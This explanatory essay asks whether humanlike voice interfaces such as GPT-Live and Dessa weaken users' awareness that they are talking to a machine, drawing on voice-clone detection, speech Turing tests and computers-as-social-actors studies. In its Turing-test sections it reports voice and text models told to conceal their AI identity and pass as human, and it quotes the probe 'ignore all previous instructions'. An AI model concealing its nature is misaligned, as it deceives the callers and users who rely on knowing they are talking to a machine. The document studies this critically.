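# Whether voice interfaces erode users' awareness that they are talking to a machine

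## Talking machines and three senses of being aware of them

A voice interface lets a person use a computer by speaking to it and hearing it answer. Smart speakers that run Amazon's Alexa have one, and so does OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Early voice interfaces sounded like machines. The newest speak with human intonation, stop when the user cuts in and murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. Developers have asked whether this weakens people's awareness that they are talking to a machine. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that the audio abilities of its GPT-4o model might heighten anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human (quoted in HotHardware, *OpenAI Warns ChatGPT's Voice Mode Could Make Us Emotionally Reliant On AI*).

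A woman might talk to ChatGPT on her way to work, knowing that the voice is software because she pressed the button that starts it. She might thank it for a recipe. After a few weeks, she might tell it about trouble in her marriage and follow its suggestion to let a quarrel rest for some days. In what sense, if any, would she have become less aware that she is talking to a machine?

She still knows that she is talking to a machine, since she would give the right answer at once if anyone asked her. Her thanks are weak evidence that she has forgotten. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites older experiments in which listeners were polite even to crude synthetic voices. Researchers in the "computers as social actors" programme hold that people behave this way without believing that computers are people.

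Her confiding is harder to interpret. She may confide in the machine because it is one and will not gossip to her friends. Or the warm voice may have made her forget that her words leave a record, which she would have remembered at a keyboard. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe how OpenAI's server splits continuous talk into separate messages for the chat history and produces a final transcript for the company's analytics. She made no mistake in following the advice if it was sensible and she weighed it. But if she followed it because a calm, kind voice gave it, and would have ignored the same sentence on a screen, then her knowledge that she was hearing a machine played no part in her decision, even though she could have said at any point that it was a machine.

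### Recognition, attention and application

*Recognition* is judging correctly whether a voice belongs to a machine or a person. Suppose a man calls a restaurant, books a table for four and hangs up believing he spoke to a waiter, when software took the booking. He failed to recognize the machine, but if he had known, he might well have kept it in mind and spoken accordingly. He could also have made the opposite mistake and taken a hurried waiter for a machine. That mistake may become more common too. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who constantly risk meeting a hidden machine may default to suspecting everyone.

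*Attention* means having in mind during the conversation that one is talking to a machine, not just being able to say so when asked. Suppose a driver spends two hours at night talking to a voice assistant about a parent's death. The thought "this is a program" has not occurred to the driver since the first few minutes, though it would return immediately if a passenger asked who was on the line. The driver may still be acting prudently and saying nothing that would be awkward for a company to have on record.

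*Application* is letting the fact that one is talking to a machine guide what one discloses, believes and does. Suppose a student jokes with her voice tutor about its being a robot. She has recognised that it is a machine and kept that in mind. Yet when the tutor disagrees with her correct answer, she drops it because the tutor sounds confident. A human teacher's confidence is some evidence that the teacher is right, but a speech model can sound just as confident when it is wrong, and she has not allowed for that.

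These abilities are not fully independent, since a person who never recognised that they were talking to a machine cannot keep that fact in mind. But a person can recognise it without keeping it in mind, so a survey in which every user correctly identifies the machine does not show whether they think of it while talking or whether it affects what they do.

### What would count as erosion

"Erosion" implies a loss relative to something, so each kind of erosion needs a comparison. If three users in ten accept a wrong answer from a spoken assistant, voice may not be the cause, since three in ten might accept the same answer in writing. Comparing voice with text shows what speech adds, while comparing a human-like voice with a plainly robotic one shows what realism adds. If a robotic voice moved people as far from their behaviour with text as a lifelike one did, the cause would be speech itself,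 and making assistants sound more mechanical would not help.

For recognition, erosion means that people distinguish machines from humans less reliably when they hear a lifelike voice than when they read text or hear a robotic voice. A test of this has to include real people as well as machines. If listeners label 80 percent of machine recordings "machine" but also give that label to 80 percent of human recordings, their answers don't distinguish between the two.

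Erosion of attention would mean that the fact that they are talking to a machine comes to users' minds less often, or fades sooner, in spoken conversation than in the comparison condition. This is hard to measure because asking users what they are talking to reminds them. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect signs or on the effect of a reminder. If a user changes their behavior when reminded, that suggests they were not thinking of the fact. If nothing changes, either the user already had it in mind but gave it no weight, or it had no bearing on what they were doing. A reminder can also come across as a warning, however, and users may change their behavior for that reason instead.

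If application eroded, users of a lifelike voice would confide unwisely or accept wrong advice more often than users of text or a robotic voice, even though the nature of the machine gives them reason not to. Saying "please" to the machine does not count as erosion, and neither does every difference between voice and text. Listeners cannot reread a spoken answer or skim it for errors, and their hands and eyes are often busy, so they may miss a mistake because they had less chance to catch it. To count as lost awareness, a difference should persist when text readers get the same words at the same pace and cannot look back, or it should shrink when the voice becomes less human.

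### How the machines came to sound less like machines

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced the voice models the company launched on 8 July 2026, describes three generations of design. In the original ChatGPT voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model (the kind of system behind text chatbots) wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Siri and Alexa began with similar chains of models. Each model could start only after the one before it had finished, which caused the pause before every answer. The transcript also kept only the words, so a weary "I'm fine" and a cheerful one reached the language model as the same text. The speech model then had to infer the delivery from text alone, which helps to explain the flat or misplaced intonation. Developers have found partial remedies. According to IT之家's *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), a report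 from a Chinese technology news site, several current speech models use tags to control the emotion in the voice.

ChatGPT's next version, Advanced Voice Mode, was a speech-to-speech system, in which a single model takes in audio and produces audio. It answered faster and could pick up tone and pacing, but it still worked in strict turns. A small separate model, the turn detector, estimated from silences whether the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani, both engineers at OpenAI, explain that this never worked well because the detector cut the user off when it guessed too early and delayed the reply when it guessed too late, whereas people take over from one another in a fraction of a second. A user who paused to think could be interrupted. The main model could start only after the detector had marked the turn as over, so it couldn't say "mm-hm" halfway through the user's sentence.

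GPT-Live does not use the detector because it is full-duplex, a telecommunications term for a line that carries signals both ways at once. The model processes incoming sound while it produces its own, and many times a second it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a software tool. This lets it wait when the user hesitates and stop when the user interrupts. It also produces what linguists call backchannels, the small noises listeners make to show they are following. Research groups had already described full-duplex speech models, with Gausen and colleagues citing examples from 2023 onwards, and OpenAI made one the default voice of ChatGPT.

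When a request needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. When a person says "got it" before answering a question, the asker can reasonably infer that the person has understood it. In GPT-Live, the "got it" comes from one model and the answer may come from another, so sounding attentive is weak evidence that the answer will be good.

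In OpenAI's own comparisons, people who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode, both overall and for its turn-taking and naturalness. This is evidence that the cues have faded, but not that awareness has, since a person can prefer the smoother system while keeping fully in mind that it is a machine. The two may still be linked. A long delay or a badly timed interruption is a clue for a caller who does not know whether they are talking to a machine. For an app user who does know, the same glitch may serve as an unplanned reminder. If so, removing it would make even people whom no voice could fool less attentive to the fact that they are talking to a machine. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by having the same people hold similar conversations on GPT-Live and both older voice modes, which OpenAI kept available at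 launch, although the systems differ in more than timing.

Some cues that the speaker is a machine remain. eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* reports that the assistant spoke with a heavy American accent and in bookish phrases during a live demonstration of Hindi translation, and OpenAI says that GPT-Live may sound non-native in certain languages. Uberti and Malkani also concede that the voice model cannot hide the delay when a background answer takes very long. The accent problem is already shrinking. A newer model, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October 2026 and outside developers on 19 November. It pronounces many languages better and keeps its voice and accent steadier when it switches between them, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

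Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, has gone further by training a full-duplex model, Dessa, only on recorded human conversation, with no text. Co-founder Jack Dorsey announced it on 23 October 2026. On Block's *Dessa* page, visitors can hear the model laugh mid-sentence, supply a film title that the other speaker has forgotten, and gasp at a surprise before answering in a voice close to tears. Block chose these recordings, which show what the model can do at its best but not how often it does so or how it would fare with a stranger trying to catch it out. Dessa is a research preview with no public release. Block is giving a small group of safety researchers early access to look for risks the company has not anticipated, though IT之家 describes the focus more narrowly, as the danger that such voices deceive people.

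In one of the clips, IT之家 reports, Dessa talks about being worn out from work in a voice that sounds tired. A model that has learned only from people talking to each other will tend to produce the things people say about themselves, including things that cannot be true of a machine. Users of such a system would lose a cue that doesn't depend on how the voice sounds, namely wording typical of an assistant.

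### Announced and unannounced machines

How much the fading of these cues matters depends on what other evidence the listener has. In an announced setting, something besides the voice shows that the other party is a machine. The user has opened an app, for example, or bought a smart speaker. An unannounced setting has no such signal. The standard example is a telephone call to a business, where the caller may well expect a person and has no screen. Gausen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "explicit" and "embedded" deployments, and point out that on a telephone the user encounters only the voice.

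The device alone does not determine whether a setting is announced. A call is announced if it opens with a recorded notice that the system is automated. The same conversation can also be announced to one listener but not to another. OpenAI lists bedtime stories among the things people use ChatGPT's voice for, and the parent who starts the story knows that a machine is telling it, but a small child in the room may not.

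Users seldom fail to recognize a machine that has been announced as one, so any erosion in announced settings has to be of attention or application. Much voice use happens in these settings. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, though the figure includes people who only dictate text and may never hear a voice reply. Gausen and colleagues note that on-screen labels lose their effect as users grow used to them, so an announcement does not guarantee attention.

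Unannounced settings put recognition at risk, and they are becoming cheap to create. In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, with support for telephone calls, at five cents a minute, or three dollars an hour, plus the cost of the text model behind it. An early customer, Yelp Host, answers restaurants' calls about reservations and food orders. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), Yelp's chief technology officer, Alex Levy, reports that callers now speak in "fuller, more natural sentences" than they did to the older system. The announcement includes no figures and no information about whether callers learn that they are talking to software.

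Levy takes the change as a sign that the call feels different to the caller, which is probably right, but the change could have several explanations. Some callers may think they have reached a member of staff. Others may know that it is a machine but have stopped thinking about it after a minute of easy talk. Others may have noticed that this machine, unlike the last one, can handle whole sentences, and have deliberately adjusted to it while remaining fully aware that it is a machine.

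## Whether listeners can tell a machine's voice from a person's

A caller who reaches an automated restaurant host has to recognize it from what it says and how it sounds. Most experiments on this skill use a simpler task than a phone call. Listeners hear a few seconds of recorded speech and judge whether the speaker is a person or an AI. If half the recordings come from each, guessing is right 50 percent of the time on average.

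### Recorded voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers from the United States with a tool from ElevenLabs. In a matching experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words, one after the other, and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, they answered "same" about 80 percent of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" for only 11 percent of pairs, so listeners were not simply giving that answer every time.

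The researchers then asked 300 other people to judge single clips as real or AI-generated. These listeners correctly identified 67 percent of the real voices and 61 percent of the clones, which is better than guessing, but a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones. They did better with longer clips, and with speakers who answered a question in their own words instead of reading a sentence aloud. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, so the result may not apply to a voice heard for several minutes.

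Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found listeners even less able to tell human and AI voices apart. They used recordings of 40 people, a clone of each person's voice, and 40 generic AI voices not based on any particular person. Each of their three experiments had 50 British listeners. When listeners heard human recordings mixed with clones, they judged 62 percent of the human recordings and 58 percent of the clones to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers were testing for "hyperrealism", an effect others had found in which people judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real faces. They found no such effect for voices overall, although listeners rated some individual clones as more real than the people they copied.

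Lavan and colleagues cut breaths, clicks and hesitations out of all the recordings, human and synthetic. This kept listeners from judging by obvious flaws, but it also removed cues that they would have on the telephone. It may also have made the real people sound less human.

### Ability and bias

A listener who readily answers "human" will score well on people and badly on clones, whatever her ability. In the experiment where Lavan and colleagues mixed all three kinds of voice, listeners called 72 percent of the people and 70 percent of the clones human. A listener who answered at those rates for 100 people and 100 clones would be right about 72 people and 30 clones, or 102 voices out of 200 (51 percent).

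Now suppose someone warns her that clones are everywhere, and she answers "human" for only 50 of the people and 48 of the clones. She now identifies 52 clones correctly, up from 30, but she also mistakes 50 real people for machines, up from 28. Her total is still 102 out of 200, so her higher score on the clones reflects a change in her bias rather than a better ability to tell them from people.

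Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of human voices that a listener calls human, and F the share of synthetic voices that she calls human. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. Her sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A d′ of zero means she cannot tell a machine's voice from a person's, and a negative c means she is biased towards answering "human". In the example, the warning moves c from about −0.55 to almost zero, while d′ stays at about 0.05.

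On this scale, the average rates in Barrington and colleagues' study give a d′ of roughly 0.7. Lavan and colleagues report 1.30 for telling people from generic AI voices when those were the only two kinds present, and 0.10 for telling people from clones. Listeners still took the generic voices for human about 40 percent of the time, so those voices were already fairly lifelike. The added realism of the clones removed nearly all of the listeners' ability to tell the difference, so a more lifelike voice does erode recognition, at least for short recordings.

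Clones also affected how listeners judged real human voices. The 40 human recordings were identical throughout, yet listeners called 81 percent of them human when they were mixed with generic AI voices and only 62 percent when they were mixed with clones. Lavan and colleagues suggest that listeners who heard convincing clones began to second-guess themselves. This gives some support to Gausen and colleagues' worry that hidden machines will make people suspicious of everyone, although the listeners knew that many of the voices were fake.

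In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played Lavan's human recordings and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each clip only once. Listeners were right 54 percent of the time, with a d′ of 0.20, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right. Those who said they relied on inflection called more of the voices real but were no more accurate. Those who said they listened for breathing did slightly better, even though Lavan's team had cut the breaths out. Ivory and colleagues tested eight such cues, so the breathing result may be due to chance.

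People who play the online quiz described in Lancaster University's *Speech editions* do better, averaging about 70 percent over 1,681 completed attempts. But the players choose to take part, the synthetic clips come from a 2019 dataset, and a third of those clips were included because they sound poor. The score reflects how much easier the task was a few years ago.

In one study, brief practice did not clearly improve listeners' ability to tell human speech from AI speech, though practice does help people follow unfamiliar accents. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, had 30 native Mandarin speakers judge 297 recorded sentences, listen for about 12 minutes to stories labeled "human" or "AI", and then judge 297 new recordings. Their sensitivity to human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, an increase that could be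 due to chance. Their bias toward one answer changed much more. Yang and colleagues think the labeled stories, two thirds of which were AI, may have made listeners more inclined to answer "AI", as the warning did in the example above.

The team also recorded the listeners' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and measured how it followed changes in the loudness of the speech. Before the training, this response did not differ between human and synthetic speech. Afterwards it did, at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds, though other analyses of the recordings showed little. The auditory system may pick up a difference that the listener cannot yet use. However, everyone in the experiment had the training, so the change could have come from hearing several hundred sentences rather than from the training.

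### Overheard conversations

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe in *Human or Machine?* as the first Turing test for systems that both take in and produce speech. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by its conversation.

Twenty-eight people talked to nine systems in a recording studio, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Chinese models. Each dialogue lasted 20 to 60 seconds. By default, the systems tended to mention that they were assistants, so the researchers had the human speaker open some dialogues with an opinion, as one might to a friend. In most of the others, they gave the system a role, such as the speaker's mother or a taxi driver, and told it not to reveal its identity and, in some cases, to sound more human. They discarded any dialogue in which the system still said what it was.

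The researchers added conversations between people and a set of "pseudo-human" dialogues, in which synthetic voices read both parts of a script. Some of these scripts came from real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. In an online game, 397 people listened to dialogues and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human or a machine.

| Second speaker | Share of judgments "human", English | Share of judgments "human", Chinese |
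|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 70% |
| Pseudo-human voice | 26% to 38% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Most convincing system | 31% (Kimi-K1.5) | 23% (GPT-4o) |
| Least convincing system | 7% (Qwen3) | 10% (ChatGLM) |

No system's rate came close to the rate for people, but the English figures are rough. The rate for people across both languages is also 70 percent, so English judgments were probably a small part of the total.

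Overall the judges were right 73 percent of the time, but someone who always answered "machine" would have scored 67 percent, because about two thirds of the dialogues contained a synthetic second speaker. Sensitivity (d′) is a better measure. The judges answered "human" 70 percent of the time when the speaker was a person and 16 percent of the time when it was one of the nine systems, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. That is more than ten times the figure for Lavan's clones, so the judges could tell most of these machines from people.

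### What gave the machines away

Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students in AI rate dialogues on 18 features, from 1 for machine-like to 5 for human-like. The voice systems came close to people in remembering the conversation, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress. They seldom said "um", hedged with words like "probably" or took an audible breath, and the emotion in their voices was weak or did not suit the words. They also agreed, thanked and apologized too much, and spoke in a formal, written style.

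The machines' ratings may be too low because the three experts who checked the students' ratings knew which speakers were machines. They revised 29 percent of the ratings, by two points on average. The students were also not the people who played the game, so it is uncertain which of these features the players noticed.

Even so, the list suggests why conversation was harder for machines than single sentences. Lavan's clones read lines such as "The rainbow is a division of white light into many beautiful colours", which need no particular feeling and don't reply to anyone. In a conversation, the stress and tone have to fit what the other person has just said. Barrington and colleagues' finding that unscripted speech is easier to judge is consistent with this. Voice quality may also explain part of the gap, since the nine systems did not speak with ElevenLabs clones. But it can't explain all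 of it, because judges took the pseudo-human voices, which had natural scripts, for people more often than they took most of the conversational systems for people.

The recordings also contained evidence that the judges did not use. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the 18 ratings and use them to classify the speaker as human or machine, and it classified 96 percent of the test dialogues correctly. Some of that evidence may have come from the recording conditions, since part of the human speech was taken from older datasets.

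Judges who described themselves as most familiar with AI got 78.8 percent right, against 64.2 percent for the least familiar. Younger judges also did better than older ones, while gender and education made little difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to experience, which is plausible because frequent users of voice assistants will have heard their constant agreement and even rhythm. But a bias toward answering "machine" could produce the same pattern. Most of the voices in the test were synthetic, so a judge who was quick to say "machine" would score higher without hearing any better, and one who said it every time would have beaten the least familiar group. Li and colleagues report accuracy for these groups but not sensitivity, so their figures can't show which explanation is right.

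### How far the result reaches

Some of Li and colleagues' choices made the machines harder to detect. The judges overheard a conversation and could not ask questions. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed the delay before a turn-based system answered, a cue that callers had at the time. They also dropped a considerable share of the human dialogues with interruptions, because many systems could not yet imitate interruptions, so the people sounded more orderly than usual.

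Other choices made the machines easier to detect. The judges knew they were looking for machines and had no other task, whereas someone booking a table has to think about the booking. It is hard to say which set of choices mattered more.

The age of the systems is a bigger limitation. The game's results run to September 2025, ten months before GPT-Live, and GPT-Live and Dessa were built to improve several of the features that gave the machines away. There seems to be no published test in which people talk live to a full-duplex system and then judge whether it was a person or a machine. The rates of 7 to 31 percent describe 2025 systems, and the newest ones probably do better, though nobody has shown by how much.

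### Speech compared with text

Machines have already passed the Turing test in writing. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half of these games. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent when told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36 percent without that persona. In a repeat with 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona won 59 percent. The judges were not guessing blindly, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won only 23 percent of the shorter games and 17 percent of the longer ones. Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would rather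 than by showing how much they knew.

This 73 percent and the best speech system's 31 percent are on different scales. Li's judges heard one dialogue at a time and could call every speaker human, or none, while Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose between two partners. Signal detection theory allows a rough conversion. Under its usual assumptions, a judge with sensitivity d′ picks correctly from a pair with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1.5 gives about 86 percent, so Li's nine systems would have won about 14 percent of such games, still far below 73 percent.

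Part of the gap between the text and speech results comes from the choice of model and instructions, but GPT-4o allows a closer comparison. Jones and Bergen cite an earlier text experiment in which judges talked to one partner at a time and took GPT-4o, with a persona, for a human 77 percent of the time. In Li and colleagues' speech test, where GPT-4o was also usually given a role, the figure was about 25 percent. The instructions differed, and only the text judges could ask questions. That should have helped them recognize the machine, but they still did worse at it than the speech judges, who could only listen.

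Speech has probably made machines easier to recognize than text has, at least up to 2025. A machine that writes has to get the words right and avoid answering too fast, which Jones and Bergen prevented by delaying each message according to its length and the length of the one before it. A machine that speaks also has to get the timing, breath and tone right. Listeners have this advantage only as long as machines are bad at these things. Once a machine can speak as a person does, it can also use the slang and mistakes that helped machines pass as human in text.

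Familiarity with AI seemed to help Li's judges, but in Jones and Bergen's text experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted accuracy. Judges in those experiments had to choose between two partners, so a general readiness to say "machine" could not help them. The familiar judges in Li's speech test may therefore have been partly just more suspicious, although patterns in synthetic speech may also be easier to learn than patterns in writing.

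### When nobody has raised the question

Participants in nearly all of these experiments were told to look for machines. Ivory and colleagues argue that their results therefore overstate how well people would detect synthetic voices in ordinary life. They draw on truth-default theory, which holds that people take what they see and hear as genuine until something makes them suspicious. Their listeners leaned slightly towards answering "real" even though they knew that some of the voices were synthetic. Someone who answers the telephone without that knowledge should be much more inclined to assume that the voice is real.

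Barrington and colleagues' matching experiment comes closest to this situation, because they did not tell its listeners that any of the voices might be artificial. The listeners did notice a difference, since 59 percent answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, but only 27 percent did so when one clip was a clone. They could report the difference only by saying that somebody else was speaking. A caller who notices something slightly wrong may likewise attribute it to a bad line, a cold or a tired employee.

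Lavan and colleagues also collected some ratings before they mentioned AI. Listeners rated the clones' dominance at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 44 for the real people. The generic AI voices averaged 58, compared with 40 for the real people. A synthetic voice can make a different impression even on people who have no reason to think about machines. Nobody asked the listeners at that stage whether they were thinking of machines, so it is unknown whether any were.

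A better experiment would have people do an ordinary errand by telephone, with either a member of staff or a full-duplex voice system at the other end. Afterwards the researchers would ask them to describe whoever they had talked to, and only then mention machines. They would warn a second group before the call that a machine might answer. If only the warned callers recognized the machine, the cues would be audible but people would not normally be listening for them. If neither group recognized it, there would be no audible cues left to notice.

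Suspicion also affects how people are willing to test whether they are talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or wrote things like "ignore all previous instructions". Few people calling a restaurant would say such things if they thought a waiter might have answered.

Constant suspicion would also serve callers poorly while most voices on the telephone are still human. Li's judges recognized 84 percent of the conversational systems but also took 30 percent of the people for machines. If a caller had the same skill and one in ten of her calls were with a machine, then in 100 calls she would catch about eight of the ten machines and wrongly suspect 27 of the 90 people. Three quarters of those she suspected would be human. Most of her suspicions would be right only if machines made up more than about a quarter of her calls. Until then, she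 can reasonably assume that a voice belongs to a person unless something suggests otherwise, even though a good enough machine will fool her.

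## Social responses to voices known to be artificial

A caller who has been told that a restaurant's telephone host is automated may still apologize for talking over it and thank it before hanging up. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began to study this kind of behavior in the early 1990s, in research that became known as computers as social actors, or CASA. Their participants sat at a computer and knew that a computer was teaching or questioning them. The experiments may therefore offer some evidence about attention and application, but they offer none about recognition, since nobody had to work out what the voice was.

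The researchers tested whether findings about how people treat one another still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In an early talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) gave the example of the rule that "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Nass chose experienced computer users so confusion about computers could not explain the results.

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) held that everyone responds to media socially, automatically and unconsciously. They began the book with the usual excuses for people who confuse media with real life: children are young, novices know no better, busy people are distracted, and clever people find it a handy metaphor. These excuses all imply that the confusion is rare and unimportant, but Reeves and Nass thought it was neither. The publisher's page for the book describes people's dealings with computers as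 "identical to real social relationships".

The experiments could not have shown that people treat computers as they treat humans, because they mostly compared one computer with another, as Gong and Nass acknowledge in *Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*. Someone who is politer to one computer than to another may still be far less polite to both than to a human teacher. Researchers who have compared robots with humans, as in *One size fits all?*, found that people did not show the robots the consideration they show to humans.

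### Politeness to a computer tutor

Pupils usually describe a lesson more kindly to the teacher who gave it than to a stranger. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994), in the paper that gave the research programme its name, asked whether people likewise rate a computer more kindly when that computer asks for the rating.

*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) is the fuller report and covers two experiments with 30 participants each. In the first, a computer used text to teach participants facts about American culture, test them, give their scores and praise its own teaching. Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten did this on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. They also varied less on the same computer, as would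 be expected if people were telling white lies. The second experiment used computers that spoke and produced the same pattern. Participants in these experiments insisted that they had not been polite to the machine.

People were already polite to a computer that only displayed text, so the result gives no reason to think the voice caused their politeness. It is also weak evidence about application. A flattering rating is a little worse than a needless "please", because it misrepresents what the user thought of the lesson, but it does the user no harm and need not affect what she believes.

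### Two voices in one computer

Another early experiment, in which a computer tutored people by voice, bears more closely on belief. After the tutoring, a voice assessed the tutor's performance. This was either the tutor's voice or a different one, and it came from either the same computer or another. Participants thought better of the tutor when a different voice praised it, whichever computer the praise came from. They seem to have taken a different voice for a different speaker, even when both voices came from the same computer. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) reports a similar result from Nass and Steuer (1993), who found that the voice affected how accurate and fair an assessment seemed more than the computer did.

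People were also polite to the voice they had worked with. After a spoken task, they described that voice more kindly when it asked about itself than when a second voice asked about it.

Among people, praise from an outsider is worth more than self-praise because the outsider has less reason to exaggerate. Two recordings played by one program are not independent in this way. If participants gave the praise more weight merely because the voice had changed, they misapplied a rule about people when judging a machine. But they may have reasoned more sensibly. Radio listeners learn that a new voice usually means a new source, and a participant who was fully aware of dealing with a machine could have supposed that a separate program was doing the assessing.

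A later experiment with synthetic speech partly tested whether listeners had forgotten what they were hearing. The researchers had found that the same kind of message influenced listeners more when several synthetic voices delivered it than when one did. They then showed 40 participants that the speech was purely artificial, and the effect persisted. These participants had just been reminded, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They may have thought it irrelevant that the voices were artificial, since synthetic voices can read out the opinions of several real people.

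### Gender, personality and accent

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) used one computer to tutor people on "computers and technology" and "love and relationships", then a second to praise the tutor. Each computer had a male or female voice. Participants found the praise more convincing in a male voice. They rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and less informative about technology than the male-voiced one. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, all of them said the voice's gender made no difference and that it would be ludicrous to apply gender stereotypes to computers.

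The voices in that study were recordings of people. A participant could have been responding to the real woman who read the facts aloud, even though she had not chosen them. Speech that is obviously synthetic removes this possibility. In one experiment, participants considered a series of dilemmas and heard a synthetic voice give arguments for one of two options in each. The voice had an average pitch of 220 hertz to sound female or 115 hertz to sound male. Participants accepted the "male" computer's suggestions more often. They also rated the voice of their own gender as more trustworthy and attractive.

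This is among the clearest signs of a failure of application in the programme, because the pitch of a synthesizer is a setting that has no bearing on whether the advice is good.

Nass and Lee (2001) studied personality instead of gender. They made a synthetic voice sound extroverted or introverted by changing its speed, volume, pitch and pitch range, and had it present books on a shopping site to extroverted and introverted participants. People who heard a voice that matched their own personality liked it better, trusted the description and the reviewer more, and were more likely to buy the book. How closely the synthetic voice resembled the participant's own did not matter. Participants seem to have heard a personality in the voice, although it was obviously a machine's. Preferring one voice to another requires no mistake, but trusting a reviewer more because the synthesizer speaks faster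 is harder to justify.

Newer evidence on the gender result is mixed. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou (2024) ran a modern version of the experiment with 85 American students. An app called "TutorBot" read out facts on the same two topics in voices from Amazon's text-to-speech service. Students rated the male and female voices alike on competence, knowledge, likability and helpfulness, whatever the topic. Gender norms may have changed since 1997, and the app also showed the words on the screen, which may have reduced the influence of the voice. However, they cite a 2020 study by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likable and less competent than a male-voiced one.

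Students who heard voices with a Castilian Spanish accent rated the tutor as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than those who heard American voices reading the same facts. They did not remember significantly fewer of the facts. Jones and Zellou conclude that people extend their prejudices about foreign speakers to machines. That is plausible for the knowledge ratings, because a text-to-speech voice's accent is no evidence of where the facts came from. The helpfulness ratings are more ambiguous, because a student who had to strain to follow the voice could fairly judge the app to be a less helpful product.

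### From denial to mindlessness

In his 1992 talk, Nass described the participants as showing "anthropomorphism", but by 2000 he had rejected that explanation. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed the experiments and argued that neither anthropomorphism, by which they meant a sincere belief that the computer has human traits, nor deliberate social behavior could explain the results. They instead proposed mindlessness, an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People act mindlessly when a familiar setting calls up old categories and habits, and they overlook what is new about the situation.

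1. People respond socially to computers.
2. They deny believing that a computer is a person or that it warrants such treatment.
3. So the responses do not come from that belief.
4. So they come from mindlessness. A few cues, such as words, a voice or a job that people usually do, set off habits learned with people, and the user fails to attend to the signs that the thing is a machine.

The denials are credible but limited. People say much the same even when they aren't being asked to admit to something embarrassing, such as sexism or sparing a computer's feelings. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a preregistered online study, 975 participants rated 26 entities. They judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but they rated AI systems' capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. A user can therefore deny that the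 machine is a person and still believe that it is more than an ordinary tool.

The denials don't show that belief plays no part. They rule out the belief that the computer is a person, but not other beliefs that could lead to the same behavior, such as that a new voice means a new program or that a well-made product would have a better accent.

People also give these denials after reflection, and their judgment then may differ from their reaction a minute earlier. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found a similar gap in a different setting. They asked people to give a computer instructions and estimate the time between events, because people tend to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel that they caused the result. The estimates gave no sign that participants felt they had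 caused the final outcome, but participants said that they had when the outcome was meaningful and the instruction specific. Nass and Moon could cite such a gap in their favor, since a person can respond automatically and later sincerely deny it.

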